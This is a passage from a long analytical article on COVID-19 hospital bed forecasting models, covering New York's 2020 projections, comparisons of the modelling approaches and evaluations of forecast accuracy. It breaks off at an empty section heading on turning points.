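Cuomo's explanation was that New Yorkers had followed the rules better than the modellers expected. This fits the projection of 110,000 beds well, because it assumed that distancing would have little effect. In the uncontrolled epidemic modelled in Report 9, about one person in fifty catches the virus each day at the peak, which in New York would be about 390,000 people a day. If 3% of them went to hospital, as in Britain's first wave, and stayed ten days, they would fill 117,000 beds. So 110,000 was a reasonable estimate for a state that did nothing, but New York had already closed its schools, bars and gyms by 17 March, the day Cuomo announced the estimate.

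New infections may have stopped rising within days of those closures. Political Calculations' *Lessons from a 20-20 Hindsight View of 2020's Coronavirus Pandemic* (2023) cites two later estimates of the peak, one of more than 60,000 infections a day on 19 March and the other of almost 100,000 a day on 24 March. Hupert calculated from antibody tests that about 2% of infected people in New York City went to hospital. At that rate, and with ten-day stays, the two estimates imply 12,000 to 20,000 occupied beds, which fits the recorded peak. If they are right, infections had peaked, or were about to, when Cuomo announced that the state might need 140,000 beds. Limited testing hid this, and confirmed cases were still rising. The two dates fall on either side of the stay-at-home order, so the estimates can't separate the order's effect from that of earlier closures and voluntary caution.

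IHME overestimated hospital demand in New York but underestimated deaths, so better compliance does not explain its error. On 1 April, it projected more than 70,000 hospital patients in New York for 10 April, nearly four times the actual 18,569, according to *Virus Deaths Mount, but New York Avoids Predicted Surge at Hospitals*, a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda. At the same time, it expected about 16,000 deaths in the state, but more than 30,000 people had died by the summer. If people had simply cut their contacts more than IHME assumed, both forecasts would have been too high. IHME had also already assumed that states would close down and stay closed, although Mother Jones (2020) suggested that its figures had fallen because the restrictions were slightly stricter than the model assumed.

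The problem was therefore in how IHME converted deaths into beds. Murray, IHME's director, told ProPublica that early federal data had suggested more than 11 hospital admissions for every death. IHME lowered this to about seven in early April, and the ratio later fell to about four. With a ratio of 4 instead of 11, IHME's projection of 73,000 beds would have been about 27,000. Murray thought doctors had at first admitted almost anyone they suspected of having COVID-19, and later only people who needed oxygen or more intensive care. The New York Times also mentions shorter ward stays, but the same revision lengthened ICU stays, which nearly offset the reduction.

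The error in McKinsey's high-compliance scenario is harder to explain. The scenario projected a peak of 75,000 beds, but the actual peak was a quarter of that and came more than two weeks earlier. By McKinsey's own estimate, compliance could explain only a small part of this gap, because the projection was only a third lower than in the scenario where distancing had little effect. McKinsey must have underestimated how quickly distancing would work, overestimated the share of infected people who needed a bed, or both. Other modellers also overestimated that share. The Harvard Global Health Institute, for example, assumed that 19% of infected people under 65 would go to hospital.

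Cuomo's "worst case" label fits only some of the figures. On 23 March he said simply that the state needed 110,000 beds. On 28 March he called 140,000 beds the worst case. On 1 April he gave 110,000 as the current projection and said that McKinsey's work would give the state a "moderate model" for planning. A hospital manager could not have known from these briefings whether 110,000 was the expected number or an upper limit.

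### What an upper limit could justify

Planning for more patients than expected made sense in March, because a shortage of beds would have led to deaths, while the main harm from a surplus would have been wasted money. This justified postponing non-urgent operations, training extra staff for intensive care and preparing sites that might never open. The exact figure hardly mattered for these decisions. Cuomo said the state could not provide more than 110,000 beds, so it would have needed to make the same effort whether the projection was 110,000 or 140,000. Only a much lower estimate, such as one in the bottom half of Hupert's range, would have given him a reason to do less.

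Ventilators were different because other states needed them too. Cuomo complained on 23 March that states were bidding against each other and driving up prices. Buying enough for every state's own worst case would have taken far more ventilators than keeping a shared reserve and moving them to wherever the epidemic was peaking.

A worst case is a much weaker justification for the nursing home directive, which put other people at risk even if the worst case never happened. The state could have written the directive to take effect only when COVID-19 patients filled a set share of its hospital beds, such as half. On 25 March, they filled 3,800 of 53,000. Even if their number had doubled every three days, reaching half would have taken more than a week, which was enough time to write such a directive and prepare separate sites for recovering patients. COVID-19 patients never filled half of the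 original beds, so the directive would never have taken effect statewide.

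## The models side by side

The projections that Governor Cuomo listed for New York differed partly because they covered different areas and scenarios. The table compares the main models on points like these. Its contact column covers only future contact, because even a model that estimates past contact from data needs an assumption about the future.

| Model | Geographic unit | Data fitted | Contact over the period ahead | Route to beds | Capacity | Main user |
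|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial, Report 9 | Great Britain; United States | Early growth in Wuhan; first British deaths | Set for each policy | Share of infections | Compared with surge capacity | UK government |
| Moghadas et al. | United States | None; values from the literature | Normal, minus people who self-isolate | Share of infections | Compared with free ICU beds | No single user |
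| IHME | States | Deaths; later also cases and hospital counts | Implied by the death curve; later predicted from mobility, masks, testing and season | Ratio of admissions to deaths | Reports beds needed beyond those free | UW Medicine, states, White House |
| Columbia | Counties | Reported cases and deaths | Changes by a fixed rule each week | Share of reported cases | Compared with four levels of hospital response | Federal agencies, states, New York City |
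| Johns Hopkins | Counties | First reported cases, as a starting point | Set by the user | Share of infections | Not modelled | California, Utah |
| CHIME | One hospital's region | Current inpatients | Percentage cut entered by the user | Share of infections | Left to the user | Hospitals |
| COVID Act Now, later version | States and counties | Cases, hospitalizations and deaths | Several scenarios | Share of infections | Compared with free beds | Governors, local officials |
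| AMA | Mexican cities and states | Confirmed cases and deaths | Latest fitted rate continues | Share of infections | Unlimited | Mexican government |
| EpiBeds | UK nations and English regions | Admissions, beds, ICU beds, hospital deaths | Latest fitted rate continues | Share of infections, split by path through hospital | Not modelled | NHS |
| Connecticut | Counties | Hospital patients and deaths | Latest measured contact, or several values | Severe infections | Patients turned away die more often | State health department |

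Many of these differences follow from who would use each model. A hospital running CHIME had little data beyond its own inpatient count, so CHIME starts from that count. Lemaitre and colleagues built the Johns Hopkins pipeline for users ranging from city health departments to federal agencies, so it makes sense to let users set the policies themselves.

IHME's March headline figure was a shortage of beds, meaning the need beyond available capacity, while AMA's figures are total need. Plotting them on the same chart would make IHME's forecast look far more optimistic than it was.

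### Four treatments of contact

The models handle contact in four ways, and most combine at least two of them.

Imperial, Moghadas et al., CHIME and the Johns Hopkins pipeline assume a value for it. Users can see that value and dispute it, but in spring 2020 there was very little evidence for any particular choice.

EpiBeds, AMA and the later COVID Act Now model infer the contact rate from past case or hospital counts. The estimate reflects everything that affects transmission, including masks and new variants, but it is always at least a week old. Holding the rate constant over the forecast period is also an assumption, and it proved wrong in the EpiBeds forecast of 1 December.

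IHME's hybrid and the Connecticut model use phone data as a proxy for contact between people. These data are nearly up to date, but the modeller has to know how movement relates to infection. In Connecticut, most measures of mobility were a poor guide to close contact.

In IHME's March model, the shape of the curve implies a level of contact that nobody chose. Daily deaths on a bell curve with growth parameter $\alpha$ and peak day $\beta$ change at the rate

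$$\Lambda(t) = -2\alpha^2 (t-\beta)$$

If each infection comes five days after the one that caused it, $R$ is roughly $e^{5\Lambda}$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, $R$ is 2.7 ten days before the peak, 1 at the peak, 0.37 ten days after it and 0.14 twenty days after it. England's first lockdown brought $R$ down only to 0.67. A forecaster who had to list "R will fall to 0.14" as an assumption would probably have noticed the problem, but forecasters can fit the curve without stating a value for $R$.

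### The CDC's collection of June 2020

Models can be compared fairly when they forecast the same quantity for the same dates, and the CDC collected such forecasts every week. On 23 June 2020, it published five national forecasts of new hospitalizations per day over the next four weeks. Two showed an increase, and three showed stable numbers or a slight decline. The forecasts for mid-July ranged from 1,000 to 15,000 new hospitalizations per day. On 17 June, the CDC had reported a range of 1,000 to 11,000 per day from six national forecasts, including one from the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center that assumed current conditions would not change.

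The table lists the seven teams in the June 23 collection. COVID Act Now and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, forecast only for individual states.

| Team | Contact over the next four weeks | Route to hospitalizations |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Rises 5% a week for two weeks; then $R$ is set to 1 | Share of infections, from state data or a national average |
| Covid19Sim | Mobility rises 20% as each state reopens | Share of infections, by state |
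| Johns Hopkins | Measures work less well once stay-at-home orders end | One share for all states |
| IHME | Adjusted for mobility and policies | Ratio to forecast deaths |
| Georgia Tech | Current conditions continue | Hospital data that some states report |
| COVID Act Now | Current conditions continue | Share of infections, from California counties |
| Los Alamos | Current measures continue | Share of infections, by age |

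Columbia, Covid19Sim and Johns Hopkins all assumed that distancing would weaken, but only two of the five national forecasts showed admissions rising. At least one of the three teams must therefore have expected flat or falling admissions despite more contact, which is possible if $R$ starts far enough below 1.

### Covid19Sim, Los Alamos and DeepCOVID

Covid19Sim is a state-level SEIR model that Massachusetts General Hospital, Harvard, Boston Medical Center and Georgia Tech launched in April 2020 to help policymakers, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *COVID-19 Simulator Informs Local Policymaking*. Its makers explain in Harvard Medical School's *Modeling COVID-19 as US restrictions lift, state by state* that they used phone data to estimate the effects of lifting restrictions.

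Massachusetts General Hospital's *Policy Simulator Methodology* (2021) describes a later version of the simulator. The model finds the course of infections that best explains each state's deaths, assuming 0.5% of infected people die. The reproduction number $R$ changes in steps. The last step comes 12 days before the data end, and the "current intervention" scenario keeps $R$ at that value. Most people who died in those 12 days had caught the virus about three weeks before their deaths, so the deaths are very weak evidence of how much contact people had in the same 12 days. The model estimates free beds from hospitals' annual cost reports, counting beds in burn and cardiac units that could take other intensive care patients.

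The Los Alamos model forecasts reported cases without simulating who infects whom. Castro, Fairchild and colleagues (2021), in *COFFEE*, define the growth rate as

$$\kappa_t = \frac{C_t}{C_{t-1}} - 1$$

where $C_t$ is the total number of cases reported up to day $t$. If a state had 10,000 cases yesterday and adds 100 today, $\kappa$ is 1%. Were it to stay at 1%, daily cases would grow to 132 in four weeks. For daily cases to stay at 100, $\kappa$ would have to drift down to about 0.8%.

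The model starts with the recent trend in $\kappa$ and moves gradually towards the path that keeps daily cases constant. On forecast day $k$, the trend has the weight

$$w_k = 1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{\omega}\right)^2$$

until the weight reaches zero. With an $\omega$ of 14, the trend counts fully on the first day, for 75% on the eighth, and not at all from the fifteenth. The model tries different values of $\omega$ on the last two weeks of data and favours those that would have worked best. Castro and colleagues give a behavioural reason for the design: when cases rise, people become more careful or governments step in, and when cases fall, people relax.

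Constant daily cases mean an $R$ of about 1, and Columbia's forecast also ends at that value. The CDC placed Columbia among the teams that expected distancing to change and Los Alamos among those that expected existing measures to continue. But if the Los Alamos model worked in June 2020 as later described, the two teams assumed much the same about the second half of the period. The Los Alamos team could assume that the rules would stay the same while behaviour changed.

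DeepCOVID, from Georgia Tech, is a neural network, a program that learns statistical relationships from examples. Rodríguez, Tabassum and colleagues, in *DeepCOVID*, fed it two dozen kinds of data, including cases, tests, ICU patients, visits to shops and workplaces, and readings from digital thermometers. The network is very small for a neural network, with three hidden layers of 10, 5 and 2 units, because the team had only a month of useful data when it began in April. To get a range of forecasts, the team trains 80 copies on different random samples of the data. Each forecast becomes part of the training data for the next step ahead, so its uncertainty carries into later forecasts.

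DeepCOVID has no contact rate. It can pick up an increase in movement that has already begun, and it reproduces the weekend dip in reported admissions. But it has no setting for a policy that hasn't started yet, so officials couldn't have used it to answer the questions they asked the Connecticut team about reopening schools.

### How far apart four weeks of contact can take two forecasts

Suppose two teams agree on today's number of daily infections, and each infection comes five days after the one that caused it. Over 28 days, daily infections multiply by $R^{28/5}$. If one team assumes an $R$ of 0.9, it forecasts a fall to 0.55 times today's number. If the other assumes 1.2, it forecasts a rise to 2.8 times today's number, about five times the first team's forecast. Both values of $R$ would have seemed plausible in June 2020.

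The table applies three of the June assumptions to both starting values. It treats a 20% rise in mobility as a 20% rise in contact, which probably overstates the effect of mobility.

| Assumption | Infections after 28 days, $R$ starts at 0.9 | Infections after 28 days, $R$ starts at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current conditions continue | 0.55 times | 2.8 times |
| Columbia: up 5% a week for two weeks, then $R$ = 1 | 0.91 times | 2.0 times |
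| Contact up 20% at once | 1.5 times | 7.7 times |

Columbia's rule keeps the results within a factor of about two, because any error in the starting value of $R$ stops mattering after two weeks. But the rule can't produce a surge that continues into a third week. A team that holds $R$ constant can forecast such a surge, but its forecast will be badly wrong if its estimate of $R$ is slightly off.

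Admissions respond less than infections to changes in contact. If people reach hospital about nine days after infection, admissions on day 28 depend on infections up to day 19, and a fivefold gap in infections becomes a threefold gap in admissions. Different assumptions about contact over the four weeks could therefore explain much of the fifteenfold range in the CDC's collection, but probably not all of it. The teams must also have disagreed about how many people were already infected or how many of them would need a hospital.

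### Three routes to an admission

Five of the seven teams estimated hospital admissions by multiplying infections by the share expected to need hospital care. Shares used that spring included 2.5% in CHIME and 10% in California's runs of the Johns Hopkins model, so the same number of infections could produce four times as many admissions in one model as in another. In June, two of the teams applied California's rates or a single national share to every state, which underestimates the beds needed in a state with many old people.

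IHME estimated hospital admissions from deaths. The COVID Tracking Project's *Weekly update unchecked new cases turn deadly* counts 4,872 deaths reported in the week to 15 July, or about 700 a day. Since March, IHME had used or observed ratios ranging from 4 to 11 admissions per death, which would give between 2,800 and 7,700 admissions a day. Deaths lag behind admissions and had risen by 29% in a week, so a forecaster who matched deaths to the same day's admissions would have underestimated admissions.

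DeepCOVID forecast admissions from past admissions, so it did not need a share or ratio to convert other figures into admissions. But ten states, including California and Texas, and the District of Columbia did not report new admissions. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated the missing numbers from the patients currently in hospital and in intensive care, with an assumption about how many recover or die in a week, so the forecasts for these places also depended on a conversion.

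New Mexico later used a mixture of these approaches. *How New Mexico Leveraged a COVID-19 Case Forecasting Model* (Castro, 2021) describes CHIVE, a program that converts Los Alamos case forecasts into forecasts of bed demand for the state's health department. CHIVE multiplies each day's forecast cases by the recent ratio of admissions to cases, then assigns each patient a length of stay. Finally, it scales the result to correct for recent errors. If last week's forecasts gave 200 ICU patients and hospitals had 160, it lowers the new forecast by about a fifth.

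CHIVE's ICU forecasts needed that correction because the model starts by assuming that 43% of admitted patients go to intensive care and stay an average of 14 days, all counted as ICU days. At a steady 100 admissions a day, these patients would fill about 600 ICU beds. The figure in EpiBeds is 180 or fewer, because patients who need intensive care also spend time on a ward before and after it. At state level, CHIVE's uncorrected ICU forecasts were consistently too high in autumn 2020.

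### What hospitals recorded in mid-July

The United States has no reliable count of new admissions for the dates that the June forecasts covered. *Impact of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) on US Hospitals and Patients* uses a CDC system that collected daily patient counts up to 14 July, after which hospitals had to report to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) instead. Idaho's public hospital data disappeared in the changeover, and Florida had just begun to publish current patient numbers. ProPublica's *How many people in the US are hospitalized with COVID-19* quotes the COVID Tracking Project calling its own hospital figures "unreliable, and likely an undercount".

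Reporting improved slowly. The government had justified the switch to a new federal dataset by saying that the old system reached only 85% of hospitals. On 30 July the new dataset covered 92%, according to Michigan Public (2020). The chart of admissions in the White House's *COVID-19 Press Briefing* (2021) begins on 1 August. *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information to Estimate National COVID Hospital Admission Rates* (Devine, Pham and colleagues, 2024) starts its comparison with federal data only in September 2020, when the share of hospitals reporting admissions passed 90% in the median state.

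The number of patients in hospital still shows that both ends of the June range were wrong. The COVID Tracking Project counted more than 56,000 patients on 15 July. Filling that many beds would have required an average stay of eight weeks with 1,000 admissions a day, and about four days with 15,000 a day, or somewhat longer if admissions were rising quickly.

In July 2021, when reporting was good, the White House listed 23,351 patients in hospital and 3,521 admissions a day, or 6.6 patients for each daily admission. At that ratio, 56,000 patients give a rough central figure of 8,400 admissions a day. Stays may have been longer in 2020, which would make the true number of admissions lower.

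In *Estimating COVID-19 Hospitalizations in the United States With Surveillance Data*, Couture, Iuliano and colleagues (2022) extrapolated from hospitals in 14 states to estimate 90.6 admissions per 100,000 people in July 2020, or about 9,600 a day. This estimate includes patients who had COVID-19 but were never tested or got a false negative. In 13 of the 14 states, they estimated a 28% to 67% chance that a patient had been tested, depending on age and month. Even at 67%, with a test that detects 88.5% of infections, hospitals would have confirmed only about 5,700 of the 9,600 daily admissions.

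Actual admissions were therefore probably between 5,000 and 10,000 a day, depending on what one counts. The lowest forecast was too low by at least a factor of five, and the highest was at least 50% too high. The two forecasts that showed an increase were right about the direction. The CDC (2020) reported that admissions in its surveillance network rose for two weeks in a row between 20 June and 4 July, for the first time since early April.

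Some of the spread between forecasts may have come from differences in what teams counted as a new hospitalization. Rodríguez and colleagues write that, as late as September, the CDC had not settled on a dataset to serve as the true count. A team that included suspected cases and a team that included only confirmed ones could have published quite different numbers and both been right.

Forecasts drew closer together later in the summer. On 20 August, CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) forecast 2,000 to 10,000 admissions a day for 14 September, and the estimate by Couture and colleagues for that month is about 5,100 a day. By December, CDC could plot forecasts beside reported admissions, as *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) does for the weeks from 5 October.

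### Real disagreements and different questions

One way to tell whether two models disagree is to check whether their bed projections would still differ if both assumed the same future levels of contact between people. If the projections would match, the difference comes from their assumptions about contact. For example, Imperial's projection of an unchecked epidemic doesn't conflict with an EpiBeds forecast for the next fortnight. Different assumptions about contact also explain most of the gap between Imperial's projection of American deaths under mitigation and IHME's, since IHME assumed lasting closures.

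Other differences remain after this test. Imperial and Moghadas et al. differed threefold on peak ICU demand per head in an unchecked epidemic, and the University of Utah and Intermountain Healthcare would have projected very different bed needs from the same number of infections. These are disagreements about facts, such as the share of infected people who need hospital care and how long they stay. Antibody surveys and hospital records could settle them, and later largely did.

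CHIME and AMA projected different peaks for Mexico City partly because CHIME's cuts in contact were only illustrations. The two models also assumed very different shares of infected people in hospital, and at least one of those assumptions must have been wrong.

The contact assumptions in the CDC's collection are harder to classify. The Columbia and Covid19Sim teams disagreed in their predictions of how Americans would behave as states reopened. A team that held conditions constant, though, may have believed that nothing would change, or may only have been showing what would follow if nothing did, and the CDC presented all of these projections as forecasts.

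When two models give a hospital conflicting forecasts, what it should do depends on why they differ. If they assume different shares of patients will need intensive care, the hospital can check its own recent admissions and rescale both forecasts, much as CHIVE did for New Mexico. If they assume different levels of social mixing next month, the hospital can't tell from its records which is right and has to plan for both forecasts.

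## How accurate the forecasts were

In spring 2020, almost nobody could tell a hospital with two conflicting forecasts how accurate each model had been, partly because few teams kept their old forecasts where others could check them. Researchers have since compared many of the models' forecasts with later counts. Forecasts of bed demand a few days ahead were often good. A month ahead, errors of a quarter to a half were common, and forecasts tended to fail when an epidemic changed direction, which is when hospitals most needed them.

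### How to score a forecast

The absolute percentage error is the gap between forecast and outcome as a share of the outcome. A hospital that expects 120 patients and gets 100 has an error of 20%. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages this over $n$ forecasts $\hat y_i$ and outcomes $y_i$:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\hat y_i-y_i}{y_i}\right|$$

A forecast's percentage error depends heavily on whether it counts daily or total deaths. Suppose 10,000 people in a state have died and 100 more die every day for four weeks. A forecast of 50 deaths a day is 50% too low, but the total it implies, 11,400 instead of 12,800, is only 11% too low.

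Percentage errors also don't take the prediction interval into account. The usual check on intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval. But a forecaster can capture every outcome by making the intervals too wide to be useful.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain a measure that penalizes both misses and needless width, the weighted interval score (WIS). Take an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss the outcome $y$ with probability $\alpha$. Its score is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

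$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters both expect 100 patients, but one gives a 90% interval of 95 to 105 and the other gives 80 to 130. With this single interval, they score as follows:

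| Patients who arrive | Score of the narrow forecast | Score of the wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 110 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 140 | 37.0 | 21.7 |

The confident forecaster wins if the outcome is close to 100 and loses badly if it isn't.

A score of 20 patients may be good for Texas but poor for Vermont, which has far fewer patients, so evaluators usually divide a forecast's score by that of a baseline. The US Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts from many teams, uses a baseline that repeats the latest observed value and bases its uncertainty on past weekly changes, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. A ratio above 1 means the forecast scored worse than the baseline. Scores also tend to be lower in quiet weeks, so *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a study of European forecasts, compares each pair of forecasts only on the dates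 they share.

### Deaths in New York and abroad

Chin and colleagues tested IHME's ICU forecasts for New York and found large errors in both directions. They also scored forecasts of the state's daily deaths from 25 March to 5 June 2020 by four models, from IHME, the University of Texas at Austin, Los Alamos and the independent forecaster Youyang Gu. Only 10.2% of these forecasts were within 10% of the death counts each forecaster had used to fit its model, and no model was consistently better than the others.

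Even a perfect forecast would sometimes fail this test. If 100 deaths a day are expected and the count varies only by chance, such a forecast would come within 10% on only about 70% of days. Reporting delays make the counts noisier. The models also used different versions of the count, one of which recorded a negative number of deaths on 19 April after a correction. Even allowing for these problems, 10.2% is a very poor result.

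The intervals did little better. The table gives the share of outcomes outside the 95% interval, which should be 5%.

| Model | One day ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gu, forecasts before 1 May | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Gu, forecasts from 1 May | 28.6% | 13.6% |
| University of Texas | 14.6% | 67.5% |
| Los Alamos | 40.0% | 9.1% |

The Texas forecasts became too low further ahead. By contrast, the Los Alamos intervals were too narrow for the next day's erratic count but nearly right for two weeks ahead. Los Alamos published its first forecast on 16 April, too late to influence the main decisions in New York. In March, 45.7% of outcomes fell outside IHME's intervals. That share fell to 26% in April, but only because the intervals had widened to between 300 and 2,000 deaths. After IHME switched to its hybrid model in May, the share was 47.4%.

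Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*. Several co-authors worked at IHME, including its director, Christopher Murray, and IHME's models were among those compared. The team found nearly 400 models but could include fewer than ten, mainly because the other modelling groups had not published dated copies of their forecasts. For forecasts released in June 2020, the median error in total deaths was 2.3% after one week and 16.5% after six. IHME's model ranked third at six weeks, behind those of Gu and Los Alamos, so the comparison doesn't look rigged in IHME's favour.

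The choice of measure explains much of the difference between the two studies. Friedman and colleagues scored cumulative deaths, most of which had already happened when each forecast came out. They also shifted every forecast to match the true total on its release date, which removed any error in the starting level. The median error at six weeks was 7.7% in high-income countries but 55.6% in sub-Saharan Africa.

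The results for the timing of the peak matter more to hospitals. The typical error in the predicted date was 14 days for forecasts made one week ahead and 30 days for those made eight weeks ahead. Most models put the peak too early. IHME's original bell-curve model had the smallest timing error at eight weeks, 24 days, even though its forecasts of total deaths had failed.

### What an error in deaths means for beds

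A model that derives beds from deaths multiplies its error in deaths by its error in admissions per death. If forecast deaths are 20% too high and admissions per death are 40% too high, the model projects 68% too many patients. The errors can also cancel out. If deaths are instead 30% too low, the bed forecast is almost exactly right, and the hospital cannot tell that two errors cancelled out. A model that forecasts deaths well can therefore still forecast beds badly. IHME's forecasts for New York were too low for deaths and far too high for beds.

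The death forecast also has to reach further ahead than the bed forecast. With a ten-day delay between admission and death, forecasting admissions a week from now requires forecasting deaths 17 days from now.

### Growth curves for Italian intensive care

Gitto, Di Mauro and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19*, tested three growth curves on the number of COVID-19 patients in Italian ICUs. They fitted each curve to data from 25 February up to 16, 18, 20 or 22 March 2020 and forecast the following two weeks. Two of the curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, are standard S-shapes. The third, Harvey's, relates each day's increase $y_t$ to the total reached the day before, $Y_{t-1}$, and to the date:

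$$\ln y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 t$$

The table gives the mean percentage error over all days up to each horizon, averaged over the four starting dates.

| Curve | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 1.25% | 2.96% | 7.64% |
| Logistic | 3.75% | 6.75% | 10.37% |
| Gompertz | 2.14% | 4.41% | 11.12% |

An error of 7.64% is impressive for a method that uses no information about the virus, but it is an average, and the last days of a forecast are harder to predict than the first. The forecast of 20 March had an average error of 7.5%, but its prediction for the final day was 4,773 ICU patients when there were 4,068, which is 17% too high. That was still closer than assuming no change, which would have been 35% too low.

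The test also stops on 3 April, just before the number of patients began to fall. Harvey's equation uses the logarithm of the daily increase, and a negative number has no logarithm, so the curve can't describe a fall in ICU patients.

Regional errors were much larger. The average error over 14 days was 2% for Lombardy but 94% for Veneto. The curve projected 1,008 ICU patients in Veneto for 3 April, three times the actual 335. Repeating the 20 March count would have given 236. Gitto and colleagues calculate that distributing Italy's new ICU beds according to their forecast would have cut the regions' combined shortage from 529 beds to 258. The same distribution would have given Veneto over 800 beds it didn't need. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) turns this kind of calculation into a formal score, which measures how well limited supplies would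 be divided between American states if they were allocated according to a forecast.

### Four Dutch hospitals, one to five days ahead

Baas and colleagues tested their forecasts of ward and ICU occupancy on the first wave at four Dutch hospitals. They made each day's forecast using only the data available by then, as a hospital would have to. The table gives the range of average errors across the hospitals.

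| Horizon | ICU error, in beds | Ward error, in beds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3–0.9 | 1.0–3.6 |
| 3 days | 0.7–1.7 | 1.7–5.8 |
| 5 days | 0.9–2.4 | 2.0–6.9 |

A manager could safely plan the next day's shifts with errors this small. The 95% intervals contained the ICU count 90% to 99% of the time, but the ward count only 57% to 84% of the time, probably because the intervals leave out uncertainty about arrivals and lengths of stay. Baas and colleagues consider the highest occupancy over the next three days the most useful figure for hospitals. Their central forecasts of this maximum were close, but the intervals for the wards contained the true value only 19% to 40% of the time. A hospital that used the top of the interval as its safety margin would often have been a few beds short.

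Their method was usually more accurate than the average of the past week's counts, except on the wards of two hospitals at the longer horizons. That average is a rather weak baseline, because if the number of patients on a ward falls by two a day, the average of the last seven counts is six above the latest count. The latest count would have been a harder baseline to beat.

### American models in the autumn of 2020

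*Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* (Dautel, Agyingi and Pathmanathan, 2024) compared eight sets of longer forecasts from seven groups with federal hospital data for the autumn and winter wave in eight states, including Arizona, Florida, New York and Texas. The table gives the average error in the forecast total for the 28 days after each release.

| Model | What it forecast | Average error |
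|---|---|---|
| IHME | Patients in hospital | 24% |
| Columbia | Patients in hospital | 42% |
| Covid19Sim | Admissions | 29% |
| Johns Hopkins | Admissions | 35% |
| Karlen Working Group | Admissions | 39% |
| DeepCOVID | Admissions | 49% |
| UCLA (five states) | Admissions | 52% |
| IHME | Admissions | 59% |

IHME had both the most accurate and the least accurate results. Its forecasts of admissions were far too low, but its forecasts of the number of patients in hospital were fairly accurate. This is possible only if the modelled hospital stays were too long or the two quantities were counted differently. A hospital that scheduled emergency staff from the admissions forecast would have had far too few people on duty.

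DeepCOVID and the Karlen group generally predicted a continuing rise with no peak. The other models' forecasts of the peak's size were typically off by about 50%, more often too low than too high. Dautel and colleagues had earlier scored death forecasts in a similar way, and found that the hospital forecasts varied more than the death forecasts.

They also checked the last step, which estimates how many ICU patients need ventilators. IHME used a fixed share of 54%, and CHIME's default values implied 66%. In states that reported both ICU and ventilator counts, the average share ranged from about 40% to 75% over the year. Both assumptions were reasonable on average, but either could leave a hospital short of ventilators in months when the share was higher.

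### A simple method in London, until Omicron

Lovett, Woodcock and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a pragmatic approach to predicting COVID-19-positive hospital bed occupancy*, tested a method that ordinary NHS analysts could run. It used linear regression to predict occupied beds in North West London, which has about 2.2 million residents, from the number of cases three to ten days earlier among people not protected by vaccination. Each of five age bands had its own weight. The analysts ran the regression about twice a week from July 2021 to January 2022 and sent the results to local health system leaders. The method closely resembles a regression on local cases seven days earlier, one of three methods that Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022) applied to individual NHS trusts in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*.

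| Period | Mean error | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July to 18 October 2021 | 10.8% | 98% |
| 19 October to 15 December 2021 | 20.0% | 42% |
| 16 December 2021 to 21 January 2022 | 110.4% | 8% |

The regression assumes that a given number of cases always fills about the same number of beds. The Omicron variant broke that link because it caused a different pattern of illness and many people already had some immunity from earlier infections. In the second period, far fewer outcomes fell within the forecast intervals while the average error was still tolerable, so the drop in coverage was the earlier sign of trouble. Lovett and colleagues later dated both breaks with a control chart, a factory quality-control tool for detecting long runs of unusual errors. If the analysts had used the chart at the time, they might have known sooner to stop trusting the method.

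### What the forecast hubs found

The US hub and its European counterpart have the largest collections of COVID-19 forecasts, but their main evaluations contain little about hospitals. Manley and colleagues note that the US evaluation covers only deaths and the European one only cases and deaths. The European evaluation, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, draws on 48 models and 32 countries. The US hub began collecting admission forecasts in December 2020 but had no baseline for them until September 2021. No comparable record exists for the first wave, when hospitals had the least information.

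The US hub's decisions give the best indication of how far ahead anyone could forecast admissions. Its main ensemble, which combines the separate teams' forecasts, at first covered admissions up to 28 days ahead. In September 2021 the hub dropped admission forecasts beyond 14 days because it judged them unreliable, but it kept forecasting deaths four weeks ahead. This is probably because deaths occur longer after infection than admissions do. Many of the people who will die in the next three weeks are already infected, while most of those who will enter hospital in three weeks are not.

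For admissions, the hub's four-week ensemble takes the median of the eligible forecasts, so one extreme forecast has little effect. If five teams forecast 400, 450, 500, 550 and 3,000 admissions, the median is 500, while the mean is 980. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes the ensemble as stable over time, though not always the most accurate on a given date. That stability is useful to a hospital, which can't know in advance which model will do best next month. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which uses the hub to test forecasting programs written by AI, lists statistical time-series models, machine learning and epidemiological models among the best individual entries.

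Combining forecasts doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that the Australian ensemble did worst in the first Omicron wave, the only time all four of its teams contributed.

### Why turning points are hard

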